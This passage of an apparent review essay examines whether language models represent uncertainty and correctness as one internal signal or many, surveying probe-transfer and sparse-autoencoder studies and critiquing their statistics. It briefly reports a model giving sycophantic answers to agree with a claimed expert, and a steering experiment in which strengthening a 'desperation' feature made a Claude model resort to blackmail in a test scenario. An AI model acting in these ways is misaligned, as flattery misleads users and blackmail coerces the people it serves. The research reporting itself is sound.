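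On other datasets, most probes fell to around chance, and most pairs of probe vectors had cosine similarities near zero. The main exception was maths. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on GSM8K, SVAMP and a third set of word problems, ASDiv, all worked on one another's questions. Some fact-lookup probes also transferred well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty, and they speculate that this contributes to hallucination.

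They also trained a unified probe on all sixteen datasets, and its vector was the only one with clearly positive cosines with the others. This would happen even if the sixteen signals were completely separate, because the sum of sixteen perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 1/√16 = 0.25 with each of them.

Further training seemed to bring the signals together. Cohen and colleagues tested instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and a method that adds an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and trains the model to use it. They report that both made the probes more accurate and improved transfer. The gains in accuracy look uneven, though. Averaging their best-layer results over the sixteen datasets gives 69% for Llama-3.1-8B and 73% for its instruction-tuned version, but 72% for both versions of Qwen3-14B. For Mistral, the average is 69% without the "I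 don't know" training and 67% with it. (Their layer-by-layer averages are kinder to the tuned Mistral.)

The improvement in transfer matters more here, but for Llama, some of it may come from the choice of layer. The comparison shown uses layer 26 of the original model and layer 15 of the tuned one, and probes on the original model worked best at around layer 18.

### Sparse probes and mixed training sets

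Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from seven datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They again trained probes to predict correctness, using the model's state at the end of its answer, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or maths.

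The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call those other pairs "near-orthogonal", which is an overstatement because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while random directions have cosines near zero. Pairs with higher cosines transferred better, but the correlation was only 0.59, so cosine accounted for about a third of the variation in transfer.

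They also trained sparse probes by adding a penalty λ‖w‖₁ that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so each probe uses only a short list of coordinates. The sparse probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, but for most pairs of datasets the lists overlapped by less than 15%. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the overlap was above 30%.

Short lists of coordinates are easier to interpret than cosines, but they are unstable. If fifty coordinates carry much the same information, the penalty keeps a few of them more or less arbitrarily. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used the same kind of penalty to select coordinates on different portions of the same data, and the top-twenty lists from five runs had only four coordinates in common. Little overlap between datasets is therefore weak evidence that the signals are separate.

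Azizian and colleagues then tried more varied training data:

- Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.
- Weighted sums of the six individual probes also fell short, even with weights fitted to the seventh dataset's own labels.
- A set of sixteen small neural networks, with another network choosing among them, was no better than one linear probe trained on the same six datasets.
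- One linear probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as seven specialised probes.

The first three results are discouraging for anyone who wants a probe that works on new subjects. The last shows that a shared readout exists for these seven tasks. Adding up the seven specialised probes worked about as well as training on everything, but this result can't distinguish separate signals from a shared one. Azizian and colleagues take it as further evidence of orthogonality because they expect overlapping probes to interfere with each other when added. However, probes interfere only if they point in conflicting directions. If all seven were the same vector, their sum would be that vector multiplied by seven, and it would rank answers exactly as before.

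Poor transfer made the probes much less useful for screening answers. The goal was for a probe to approve at most 30% of a model's wrong answers on an unfamiliar task, but the plain probe approved 34% on average and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious way of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but the probe then approved only 24% of the correct answers.

### General and specific directions in the same model

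A model may have a general direction even if probes transfer poorly. A probe trained on trivia learns whatever best separates right from wrong trivia answers, which may combine a general signal with cues specific to trivia. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have general truth directions, domain-specific ones, and ones that cover some domains but not others.

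The experiments mostly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also included two kinds of lie. In sycophantic cases, the model dropped its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In "expectation-inverted" cases, the user had asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the request.

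Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes transferred well among the five kinds of statement. Probes trained on those statements almost entirely failed on the two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of around 0.55, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. But one probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

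To find out what this joint probe was using, Ying and colleagues removed its direction from the activations, trained another joint probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions worked in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test involving insider trading. After removing the general directions and those shared by several domains, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but were near chance in the others.

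A near-zero cosine similarity between a trivia probe and a maths probe doesn't show that the two detect different things. The five general directions are perpendicular by construction, so their cosine similarities with one another are zero, yet each of them detects falsehood in every domain tested.

However, the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible and assuming that some gaps will remain.

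#### A better measure of similarity

Ying and colleagues also looked for a measure of similarity that would account for transfer. Theirs weights the ordinary cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

C(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The activations studied have 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 200. Because the activations hardly vary in the remaining dimensions, large differences between two probes there lower their ordinary cosine but barely change their scores. For example, the definitional and empirical probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, but the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

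In the earlier example of two noisy probes for one direction, the weighted cosine is much higher than the ordinary cosine of 0.1. The activation moved 6 units along the true direction when the model was unsure. If the model is unsure about half of the test questions, this shift adds 9 to the variance along that direction. The weighted cosine is then (1 + 9)/(10 + 9), or about 0.53.

The R² of 0.98 is slightly less impressive than it seems, because C equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any other probe whose scores closely track it must also do well. Calculating C also requires a probe trained on the new domain, which requires labels from that domain. C therefore explains why a probe did or didn't transfer, but an overseer can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a new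 subject.

#### Later training and steering

Instruction tuning didn't help transfer here, although it seemed to in Cohen and colleagues' study. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement (all but the ethical ones) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Both findings could hold, because further training could align the signals for different question sets while moving the signal for sycophantic lies away from them. In Qwen models, the separation appeared only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly.

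Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, even though that direction detected falsehood well.

Both effects are tiny, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. The general direction was also partly fitted to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, so it is hard to tell whether general directions are inherently bad for steering or whether this one contained something unhelpful for factual recall.

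### Training on a single dataset

A probe can sometimes transfer without varied training data. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) trained probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They used three small instruction-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

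Their main idea was to change the labels. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer the model generated and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict. They balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False". The probe then can't predict the label from answer length alone, for instance, even though wrong answers tend to be long, because half of the long wrong answers are followed by "True" and half by "False".

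The table gives AUROCs for a small neural network trained this way, for the best type of linear probe on TriviaQA with the same labels, and for a similar network trained to predict correctness directly.

| Model | Test set | Network, verdict labels | Linear, verdict labels | Network, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
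| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Probes trained on the new labels did better than those trained on ordinary ones in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA itself, they did slightly worse for Gemma and clearly worse for Llama, as one would expect if ordinary labels let a probe exploit cues specific to its training set. But the two setups also use activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

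These scores show modest transfer, and all three datasets contain short factual questions. A probe trained on common trivia can work on obscure trivia, but the study didn't test whether it also works on maths.

The labels also don't prevent a neural network from learning a shortcut, such as "long answer plus 'False', or short answer plus 'True'". A linear probe can't learn that rule if the activations carry answer length and the appended word separately, which might partly explain why the networks did better. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also applied the same probes to the end of the answer, without appending "True" or "False". The network still reached 0.70 on Gemma, but on Llama and Qwen it was indistinguishable from guessing.

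Lee and colleagues' results suggest that no single direction detects all hallucinations, though their title may suggest otherwise. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of responses, one factual and one hallucinated, from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and two dialogue datasets. For each dataset, they subtracted the average activation for factual responses from the average for hallucinated ones. This direction alone had an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a full linear probe. When they removed it, the AUROC fell to 0.50.

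The probe's fall to chance is not evidence for a single signal. Removing the difference between the averages gives the two groups the same mean, which leaves a linear probe with nothing to use. It would also reduce a linear "unsure" probe to chance in the earlier three-dimensional example, where knowledge gaps and ambiguity have separate features.

Between datasets, the directions had an average cosine of 0.12. To test whether noise caused this, Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and computed a direction from each. The average cosine was 0.85, so noise can't explain the low figure between datasets. They attribute that figure to different types of hallucination, but both halves of TruthfulQA also share a format, which the dialogue datasets don't, so format could explain the gap just as well.

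The directions transferred poorly to other datasets. Adapting a probe with 500 labeled examples from the new dataset still gave an average AUROC of only 0.70 in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction learned from TruthfulQA's supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.48, about chance, on answers the model wrote itself. The questions came from the same benchmark, so the probe apparently failed because the answers had a different author.

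### Why the results conflict

Variety in the training data explains some of the disagreement. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on science questions, common-sense questions and fact checking. Training on several datasets raised the scores of Mistral-7B by 42 points on science and 33 on common sense, but those of the much older GPT-2 models by at most about 5. Variety seems to help most when the training data includes something similar to the test data. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on every domain it was tested on, while Azizian and colleagues found large drops when they tested on a task held out of training.

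Some probes do worse than chance on a new dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, where chance is 0.5 and a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Reversing the predictions of a probe that scored 0.18 would raise its score to 0.82, so its predictions depend on something that is related to correctness in both datasets but in opposite directions. Answer length would have this effect if long answers were usually right in one dataset and usually wrong in the other.

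A probe can also seem to transfer better than it does if it relies on a shortcut that works across subjects. Braun and colleagues found that the number of tokens a reasoning model generated predicted its errors with an average AUROC of 0.69 across four benchmarks, because wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning. Among responses of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.52. A probe that had learned only to estimate length could therefore transfer fairly well between those benchmarks.

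#### Noise in the probes

The earlier example showed that noisy probes for the same signal can have a low cosine and still work. Real probes may well be that noisy. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 128 to 256 labeled examples were enough to train a useful probe on the same dataset, but that is far too few to estimate thousands of weights precisely.

Noisy estimates from limited training data can also hurt transfer. The linear probe in Bhandari and colleagues' table divides out the covariance between activations, which requires estimating about 4.7 million numbers for Llama-3.2-3B. The probe scored 0.58 on PopQA when trained on 20,000 examples and 0.66 when trained on all 1.22 million. Many transfer studies use fewer than 20,000 examples.

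Srey and colleagues found that neural network probes, which are more flexible than linear ones, generally transferred worse, presumably because they learned more quirks of the training set. Bhandari and colleagues found the reverse, but they had hundreds of thousands of training examples and a task that puts linear probes at a disadvantage, so the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

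#### The choice of layer

Picking the best of many layers can make probes look accurate when they are only guessing. Suppose a test set has 100 questions and the probes at all 32 layers of a model are guessing. Each probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. If the layers were independent, the best probe would score about 60% on average. Adjacent layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller. Researchers inflate scores this way when they choose the best layer using the test results instead of separate validation data.

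The choice of layer can also make transfer look stronger or weaker. Ying and colleagues picked layer 33 and their type of probe because that combination gave the best transfer among their five kinds of statement. Azizian and colleagues report their main results from the last layer, although they found similar patterns three-quarters of the way through the model. Cohen and colleagues' transfer results for Llama and Mistral come from layers 26 and 27 of 32, well past the layers where the probes worked best. Some of the disagreement might disappear if everyone reported transfer at every layer.

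#### Direction of transfer and choice of model

A probe sometimes transfers in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares probes trained on TriviaQA with probes trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The probes predicted the outcome of the model's check of its own answer. The MNLI probe scored 0.93 on TriviaQA, but the TriviaQA probe scored only 0.59 on MNLI. The ordinary cosine between the two probes was 0.13. Like any symmetrical measure, it can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both directions. The covariance-weighted cosine can differ by direction because it uses activations from the test dataset.

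Whether probes transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the same procedure to the same three datasets and found opposite results for different models. It measured how far a probe's accuracy exceeded a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome. Llama's probes kept 81% of this margin when tested on other datasets, with 15.2 points compared with 18.9 within datasets. Gemma's probes had the largest margin within datasets, but on other datasets their average accuracy was below the baseline. Qwen's also fell slightly below it. Claims that language models in general have one signal or many may therefore be too broad.

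### What correctness probes can show about uncertainty

Almost all of these probes learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, or true statements from false ones. They provide only indirect evidence about uncertainty, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one.

A correctness probe can fail to transfer between subjects even if the model has a single uncertainty direction that covers all of them. Suppose the model is unsure of most of the trivia questions it gets wrong, but most of its maths errors are slips made with full confidence. A probe trained on trivia would learn the uncertainty direction and then fail on maths, because uncertainty doesn't predict errors there. This failure would look like evidence for many uncertainty signals. Conversely, a probe that detects obscure topics might transfer well even if the model had a different uncertainty signal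 for each subject.

Automatic marking adds another complication. On PopQA, the models that Bhandari and colleagues tested often responded with requests to clarify which person or thing the question meant. The marking counted these requests as errors, even though the models may have represented their uncertainty well.

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared correctness probes with a direct measure of the model's confidence, the probability it gave its chosen answer, on multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.811 and the probability had 0.809. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.829 and 0.650. The Llama probe might be measuring little more than confidence, but the Qwen probe must be using something else as well, or a form of confidence that the output probabilities don't show.

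Probes may transfer better when their inputs are measures of uncertainty. Srey and colleagues compared nineteen kinds of probe input across trivia, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Raw activations and attention patterns worked best when the training and test data matched, but lost much of their lead when the tasks differed. Inputs such as the probabilities of the model's top tokens, or the spread of its internal states, kept more of their performance. This suggests but doesn't prove that the part of a correctness signal that transfers between subjects is closer to uncertainty than the rest.

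Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven of their short-answer datasets and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The best probes were competitive with methods that sample several answers, but no method was consistently best across models. Some probes performed near chance on certain subjects.

Braun and colleagues' word-based directions don't depend on correctness labels. With response length controlled, the internal part of their score predicted errors in three reasoning models with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.68, averaged over maths, trivia and two sets of expert questions. This is perhaps the best sign so far of an uncertainty signal that is useful across subjects, but AUROCs in this range leave plenty of room for other signals specific to each subject.

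A more direct test would be to label questions by how unsure the model is, hold correctness fixed, and check whether probes transfer between subjects. Patel and colleagues studied SAE features by comparing correct answers given with high and low entropy, and the same labels would suit this test. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart in trivia and tested in maths couldn't succeed just by detecting errors, because all the answers would be correct.

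## What do sparse autoencoders find when searched for uncertainty?

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their directions without labels, so researchers can search a trained SAE for features that respond when the model is unsure. A feature that responded to uncertainty on every subject and from every cause would be good evidence for a single signal. Searches so far have found between a few dozen and several thousand relevant features, depending heavily on the SAE and the statistical test.

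### Searching for uncertainty and error separately

Patel and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using published SAEs with one SAE per layer. Their questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects. They used half of its 14,042 test questions for the search and kept the other half for checking the results. Their split by output entropy and correctness, which leaves out the middle half of the entropy range, gives four groups:

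| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | A | B |
| High entropy | C | D |

For each SAE feature, they looked for uncertainty by comparing group C with group A (both right), and for error by comparing group B with group A (both confident). Both comparisons used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether a feature's activations tend to rank higher in one group than in the other. A feature passed if its p-value was below 0.05 and it was more active in the uncertain or incorrect group.

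| Test passed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both ("mixed") | 102 | 934 |

The strongest uncertainty features differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations. For the other two categories, the largest difference was below 0.8.

The counts are totals over 32 layers in Llama and 42 in Gemma. Because the residual stream carries information forward, one signal that lasts for twenty layers could be counted as twenty features. The 700 features in Llama are therefore not evidence of 700 kinds of uncertainty. The search also groups all causes of uncertainty together, because output entropy doesn't distinguish them.

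### What happens when the features are suppressed

To find out what the features do, Patel and colleagues set them to zero at the last token of the prompt and let the model continue. They did not change the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They tested up to five features per layer in each category, starting with those that differed most between the groups.

Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in layer 31 of Llama, near the end of the network, reduced accuracy by 10.21 points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.70 points. Patel and colleagues therefore call the uncertainty features essential, but this is true of only some of them. Of the 160 features they tested in Llama, 63 lowered entropy without reducing accuracy when suppressed individually. Suppressing those 63 together lowered average entropy by 0.38 and barely changed accuracy.

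Even the large losses don't show that Llama uses its uncertainty when picking an answer. Features in the last layers act almost directly on the output, and some always-active features there seem to regulate entropy, so removing a strong feature could disrupt the answer regardless of what that feature represents.

Incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. In Llama, 68% of the 137 tested had a near-zero effect, and the average change was −0.03 points.

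They first suppressed each mixed feature alone and kept those that lowered entropy without reducing accuracy, which left 55 of the 102 in Llama. They then suppressed the remaining features together on the held-out questions, and did the same with randomly chosen active features that had passed the same screen. The table gives accuracy and average entropy.

| Model | Nothing suppressed | Random features | Mixed features |
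|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.91%, 0.824 | 61.96%, 0.818 | 63.01%, 0.205 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.65%, 0.529 | 67.63%, 0.528 | 67.85%, 0.278 |

Some of the drop comes from the screen itself, which kept only features that lower entropy. But the random features went through the same screen and hardly changed entropy, so screening alone can't explain a drop of this size. The accuracy gains are small by comparison, at about 77 extra correct answers out of 7,021 for Llama and 14 for Gemma. They also depend on the screen. When Patel and colleagues screened Llama's mixed features for lower entropy alone, 86 passed, and suppressing those lowered accuracy by 10.78 points.

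The same features lowered entropy on two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and RACE (reading comprehension), and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.8 points. This is reasonable evidence that the features aren't specific to MMLU, though all three benchmarks use multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

Suppressing the mixed features left Llama badly overconfident, and the doubt it removed was mostly justified. Patel and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in describing these features as detrimental to output quality. With the features suppressed, Llama's average entropy was 0.205. A model's top option always has a probability of at least e^−H, so Llama's chosen letter had an average probability of at least 81%, but it was right only 63% of the time.

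### Are there really three groups?

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct their p-values for the number of features tested. If the test was two-sided, about 2.5% of features with no real effect would pass each comparison in the required direction. Ten thousand such features would produce about 250 "incorrectness" features by chance, and the search in Llama found 255. Llama's SAEs contain about a million features in total, although many are rarely active. Chance can't explain the strongest uncertainty features, which show differences of six standard deviations, but it could account for many of the weak incorrectness features. That would also explain why suppressing them does nothing.

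The labels also depend on the entropy cutoff. Patel and colleagues repeated the search with a median split, which brings back the questions in the middle of the entropy range. In Llama, only 38.7% of the uncertainty features and 7.5% of the incorrectness features kept their labels, compared with 90.2% of the mixed features, and the mixed category grew to 4.6 times its original size. In Gemma, more of the uncertainty features (61.1%) and incorrectness features (16.4%) kept their labels, but fewer of the mixed features did (63.1%).

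There are two likely reasons for this. With more questions, the tests can detect weaker effects, so a feature that narrowly failed one test may now pass both. The median split also controls for confidence less tightly. Wrong answers in the more confident half probably have higher entropy than right ones, so a feature that tracks only uncertainty would be more active on them and would also look like an error feature. This could happen to some extent even within the original quarter. The difference between "uncertainty" and "mixed" features therefore looks like a matter of degree.

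The incorrectness features may also appear inert because other features can serve the same function. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B. Suppressing any one of them did not harm the model's recipes or tyre-changing instructions, but suppressing all three made the model write sentences with placeholders where the content should be. Random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount almost never had this effect. Patel and colleagues measured the incorrectness features one at a time, so they would have missed a joint effect like this.

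### Predicting errors from three features

The mixed features were the best of the three categories at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly. A classifier using just three of them, all from layer 18, reached an AUROC of 0.787 on the held-out questions. When Llama answered only the questions to which the classifier gave at least a 60% chance of success, it answered 53% of them and got 81% of those right. Offering Llama an "I don't know" option worked much less well, since it still answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right.

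But output entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.805. An overseer who can see the answer probabilities would probably do at least as well by setting a threshold on entropy, though the abstention results don't include that comparison. The classifier does show that the activations of three features, little more than halfway through the network, provide a useful reliability signal. Those features are also more active when Llama is uncertain but right, so the classifier may be measuring mostly uncertainty. The pure incorrectness features, which should carry any separate signal of error, predicted correctness at close to chance.

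### Is the signal spread across many features?

*The Confidence Manifold* describes a more cautious search, this time only for correctness (which it calls "confidence"). The search covered the 24,576 features of an SAE at layer 6 of the small GPT-2 model. It used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so a feature needed a p-value below about 0.000002. Only 307 features passed. Each explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, compared with the over 35% the paper reports for linear probes. The authors conclude that the signal is distributed across many features.

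That may be true, but sparsity alone would keep the 6% figure low. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a feature is active on 5% of the answers, all of them wrong. It can explain at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, of the variance, because it is inactive on most of the wrong answers. In this SAE, 89% of the features were active between 1% and 10% of the time. By the same calculation, a feature active 10% of the time could explain at most about 11%.

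The probe's advantage also looks smaller when its AUROC is converted to variance explained. The paper reports a probe AUROC of 0.704 halfway through GPT-2, where the SAE sits. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, this corresponds to about 13% of the variance. Even the AUROC of 0.80 at the last layer corresponds to only about 26%. A probe can also combine hundreds of dimensions, so it should outperform any single SAE feature.

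Features for hedging language and uncertainty markers were among those most associated with wrong answers. GPT-2 was given the benchmark's answers as input, so these features may well have been responding to the wording of those answers.

### Features for unanswerable questions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing different causes of uncertainty. It looks for features in Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, using SAEs with about 131,000 features at each of two layers. The datasets include passages that leave out the answer, equations with an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a famous actor or someone with an invented name.

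They first searched on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. At layer 31, the best single features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe was about 90% accurate. Both also did well on the equations. A few of the features matched the probe on IDK, another dataset of passages, but did badly on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions. Some features worked fairly well on the actors, where the probe did badly.

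When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features with over 80% accuracy every time, but not the same ones they had picked on SQuAD. Luck can't explain accuracy this high, because the best of 131,000 uninformative features would reach only about 55% on 2,000 balanced questions, or about 60% on the 484 questions in IDK. Combining up to five features beat the best single feature only on SQuAD.

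This looks like evidence for several signals, and features that track whether a model recognises a name would fit the actor questions well. But choosing the top features on one dataset favours those that work especially well on that dataset. A feature that was 75% accurate on every dataset would be a strong candidate for a general signal, yet it could miss the top of every list. The labels also describe the questions rather than Gemma's internal state, which might show no uncertainty about an invented actor whose name resembles a real one.

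Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) also found in *Dr. No* that features depend on why a question is unanswerable. In the text model Qwen3.5-2B, they picked features that were more active when the model correctly declined to answer impossible maths problems, then strengthened them on new questions. This helped most on other maths problems and much less on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages. They conclude that no single universal signal controls abstention. However, they strengthened the features only to the extent that these were already active, so the method could have helped less on MuSiQue because the model hadn't detected that information was missing.

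*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) found features that work across different ways of expressing doubt. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B short stories about, for instance, a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. The model should say where the pencil is if the story rules out two boxes, and where it might be if the story rules out only one. The researchers used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, and did correct for the number of features tested.

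The study selected twenty features in Qwen that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Suppressing all twenty cut its rate of correct hedging from 99% to zero, while suppressing random features had no effect. The twenty features had mixed effects on types of answer they weren't selected for. When Qwen was given an "I don't know" option, it wrongly chose a definite answer in 82 stories, and strengthening the features threefold changed 30 of those answers to "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the same change moved only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5.

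So at least two ways of expressing doubt share some features. The failure on ratings is hard to interpret because Qwen was already giving the number 5 an average probability of 95% in those cases, which may have been too high for the features to change. Also, the uncertainty in all the uncertain stories comes from premises that don't settle the question. Uncertainty caused by a missing fact might involve different features.

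### Pairs of features

Uncertainty might instead show up in how features behave together. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) measured correlations between pairs of features in Gemma-2-2B on 200 high-entropy and 200 low-entropy PopQA questions. It found more strongly negative correlations for the high-entropy questions at two of thirteen layers. The reported p-values, as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁶, are almost certainly too small because they treat tens of thousands of pairs as independent, although the pairs come from only 300 features and 200 questions per group.

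A related score for individual questions predicted correctness less well than the probability of the model's top token (AUROC 0.689 versus 0.808). The score measures the angles between the directions of active features, not correlations in their activity, so it isn't a direct test of rivalry. The result comes from one model and one dataset, so it is at most an interesting lead.

### Why counting features doesn't settle the question

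Patel and colleagues found eleven times as many uncertainty features in Gemma's SAEs as in Llama's, even though Gemma's SAEs have half as many features per layer. It would be very surprising if Gemma itself represented uncertainty in eleven times as many ways. They suggest that differences in how the SAEs were built and trained are a likely cause of the gap.

#### Dictionary size

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The larger SAEs contained some entirely new features, but also finer versions and combinations of features from the smaller ones. In the paper's illustration, a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Training favours these combined features because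 one active feature can then replace two.

The same thing could happen with uncertainty. Suppose a small dictionary has separate features for "unsure", "history" and "chemistry", with perpendicular directions of equal length. A larger one might replace them with "unsure about history" and "unsure about chemistry". These two have a cosine of 0.5, and a researcher would count two uncertainty features even though the model still has only one. A small dictionary can also lead a researcher to count too few. If obscure questions also tend to be badly worded, it might have one feature for both missing knowledge and ambiguity.

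#### Retraining

Even at a fixed size, the features an SAE learns depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A search for uncertainty features might therefore return a rather different list if the SAE were retrained from a different seed, even with the same language model.

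The most important features may be more stable than that figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each from a different starting point. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions and often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

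Together, those unstable features spanned a similar subspace each time, which suggests that the SAEs represented the same subspace with different axes. If uncertainty behaves this way, researchers should compare the subspaces that uncertainty features span rather than match individual features. However, the subspace in GPT-2 had an effective dimension around 60% of the full space's dimension, so finding it again is much easier than finding a three-dimensional uncertainty subspace.

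The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested this for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE trained on 500 million tokens as a reference. Only 2% of features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet even the smallest training set gave reconstructions nearly as good as the reference. A list of uncertainty features might therefore change with further training, even if the SAE already reconstructs well.

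An SAE also leaves part of each activation unexplained, perhaps a larger part when the input is unfamiliar. Searching the dictionary will miss any uncertainty signal in that part.

#### Features that look alike

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both appear to mean "green" by these criteria. Both are active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other changes nothing.

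The two features affect different later features, so each matters for a different task. One promotes features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other promotes features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as 00FF00. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic then tested this on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 meant that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it was given only the text that activated each feature most. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also given a list of the later features that each one affects, but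 this is still far from reliable.

Anthropic found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, and strengthening just one of them made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario. That feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Two features labeled "uncertain" could differ in the same way, with one leading to hedging and the other to a request for clarification. They could also differ in whether they concern the model's own state.

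## Do different kinds of uncertainty pass through the same circuits?

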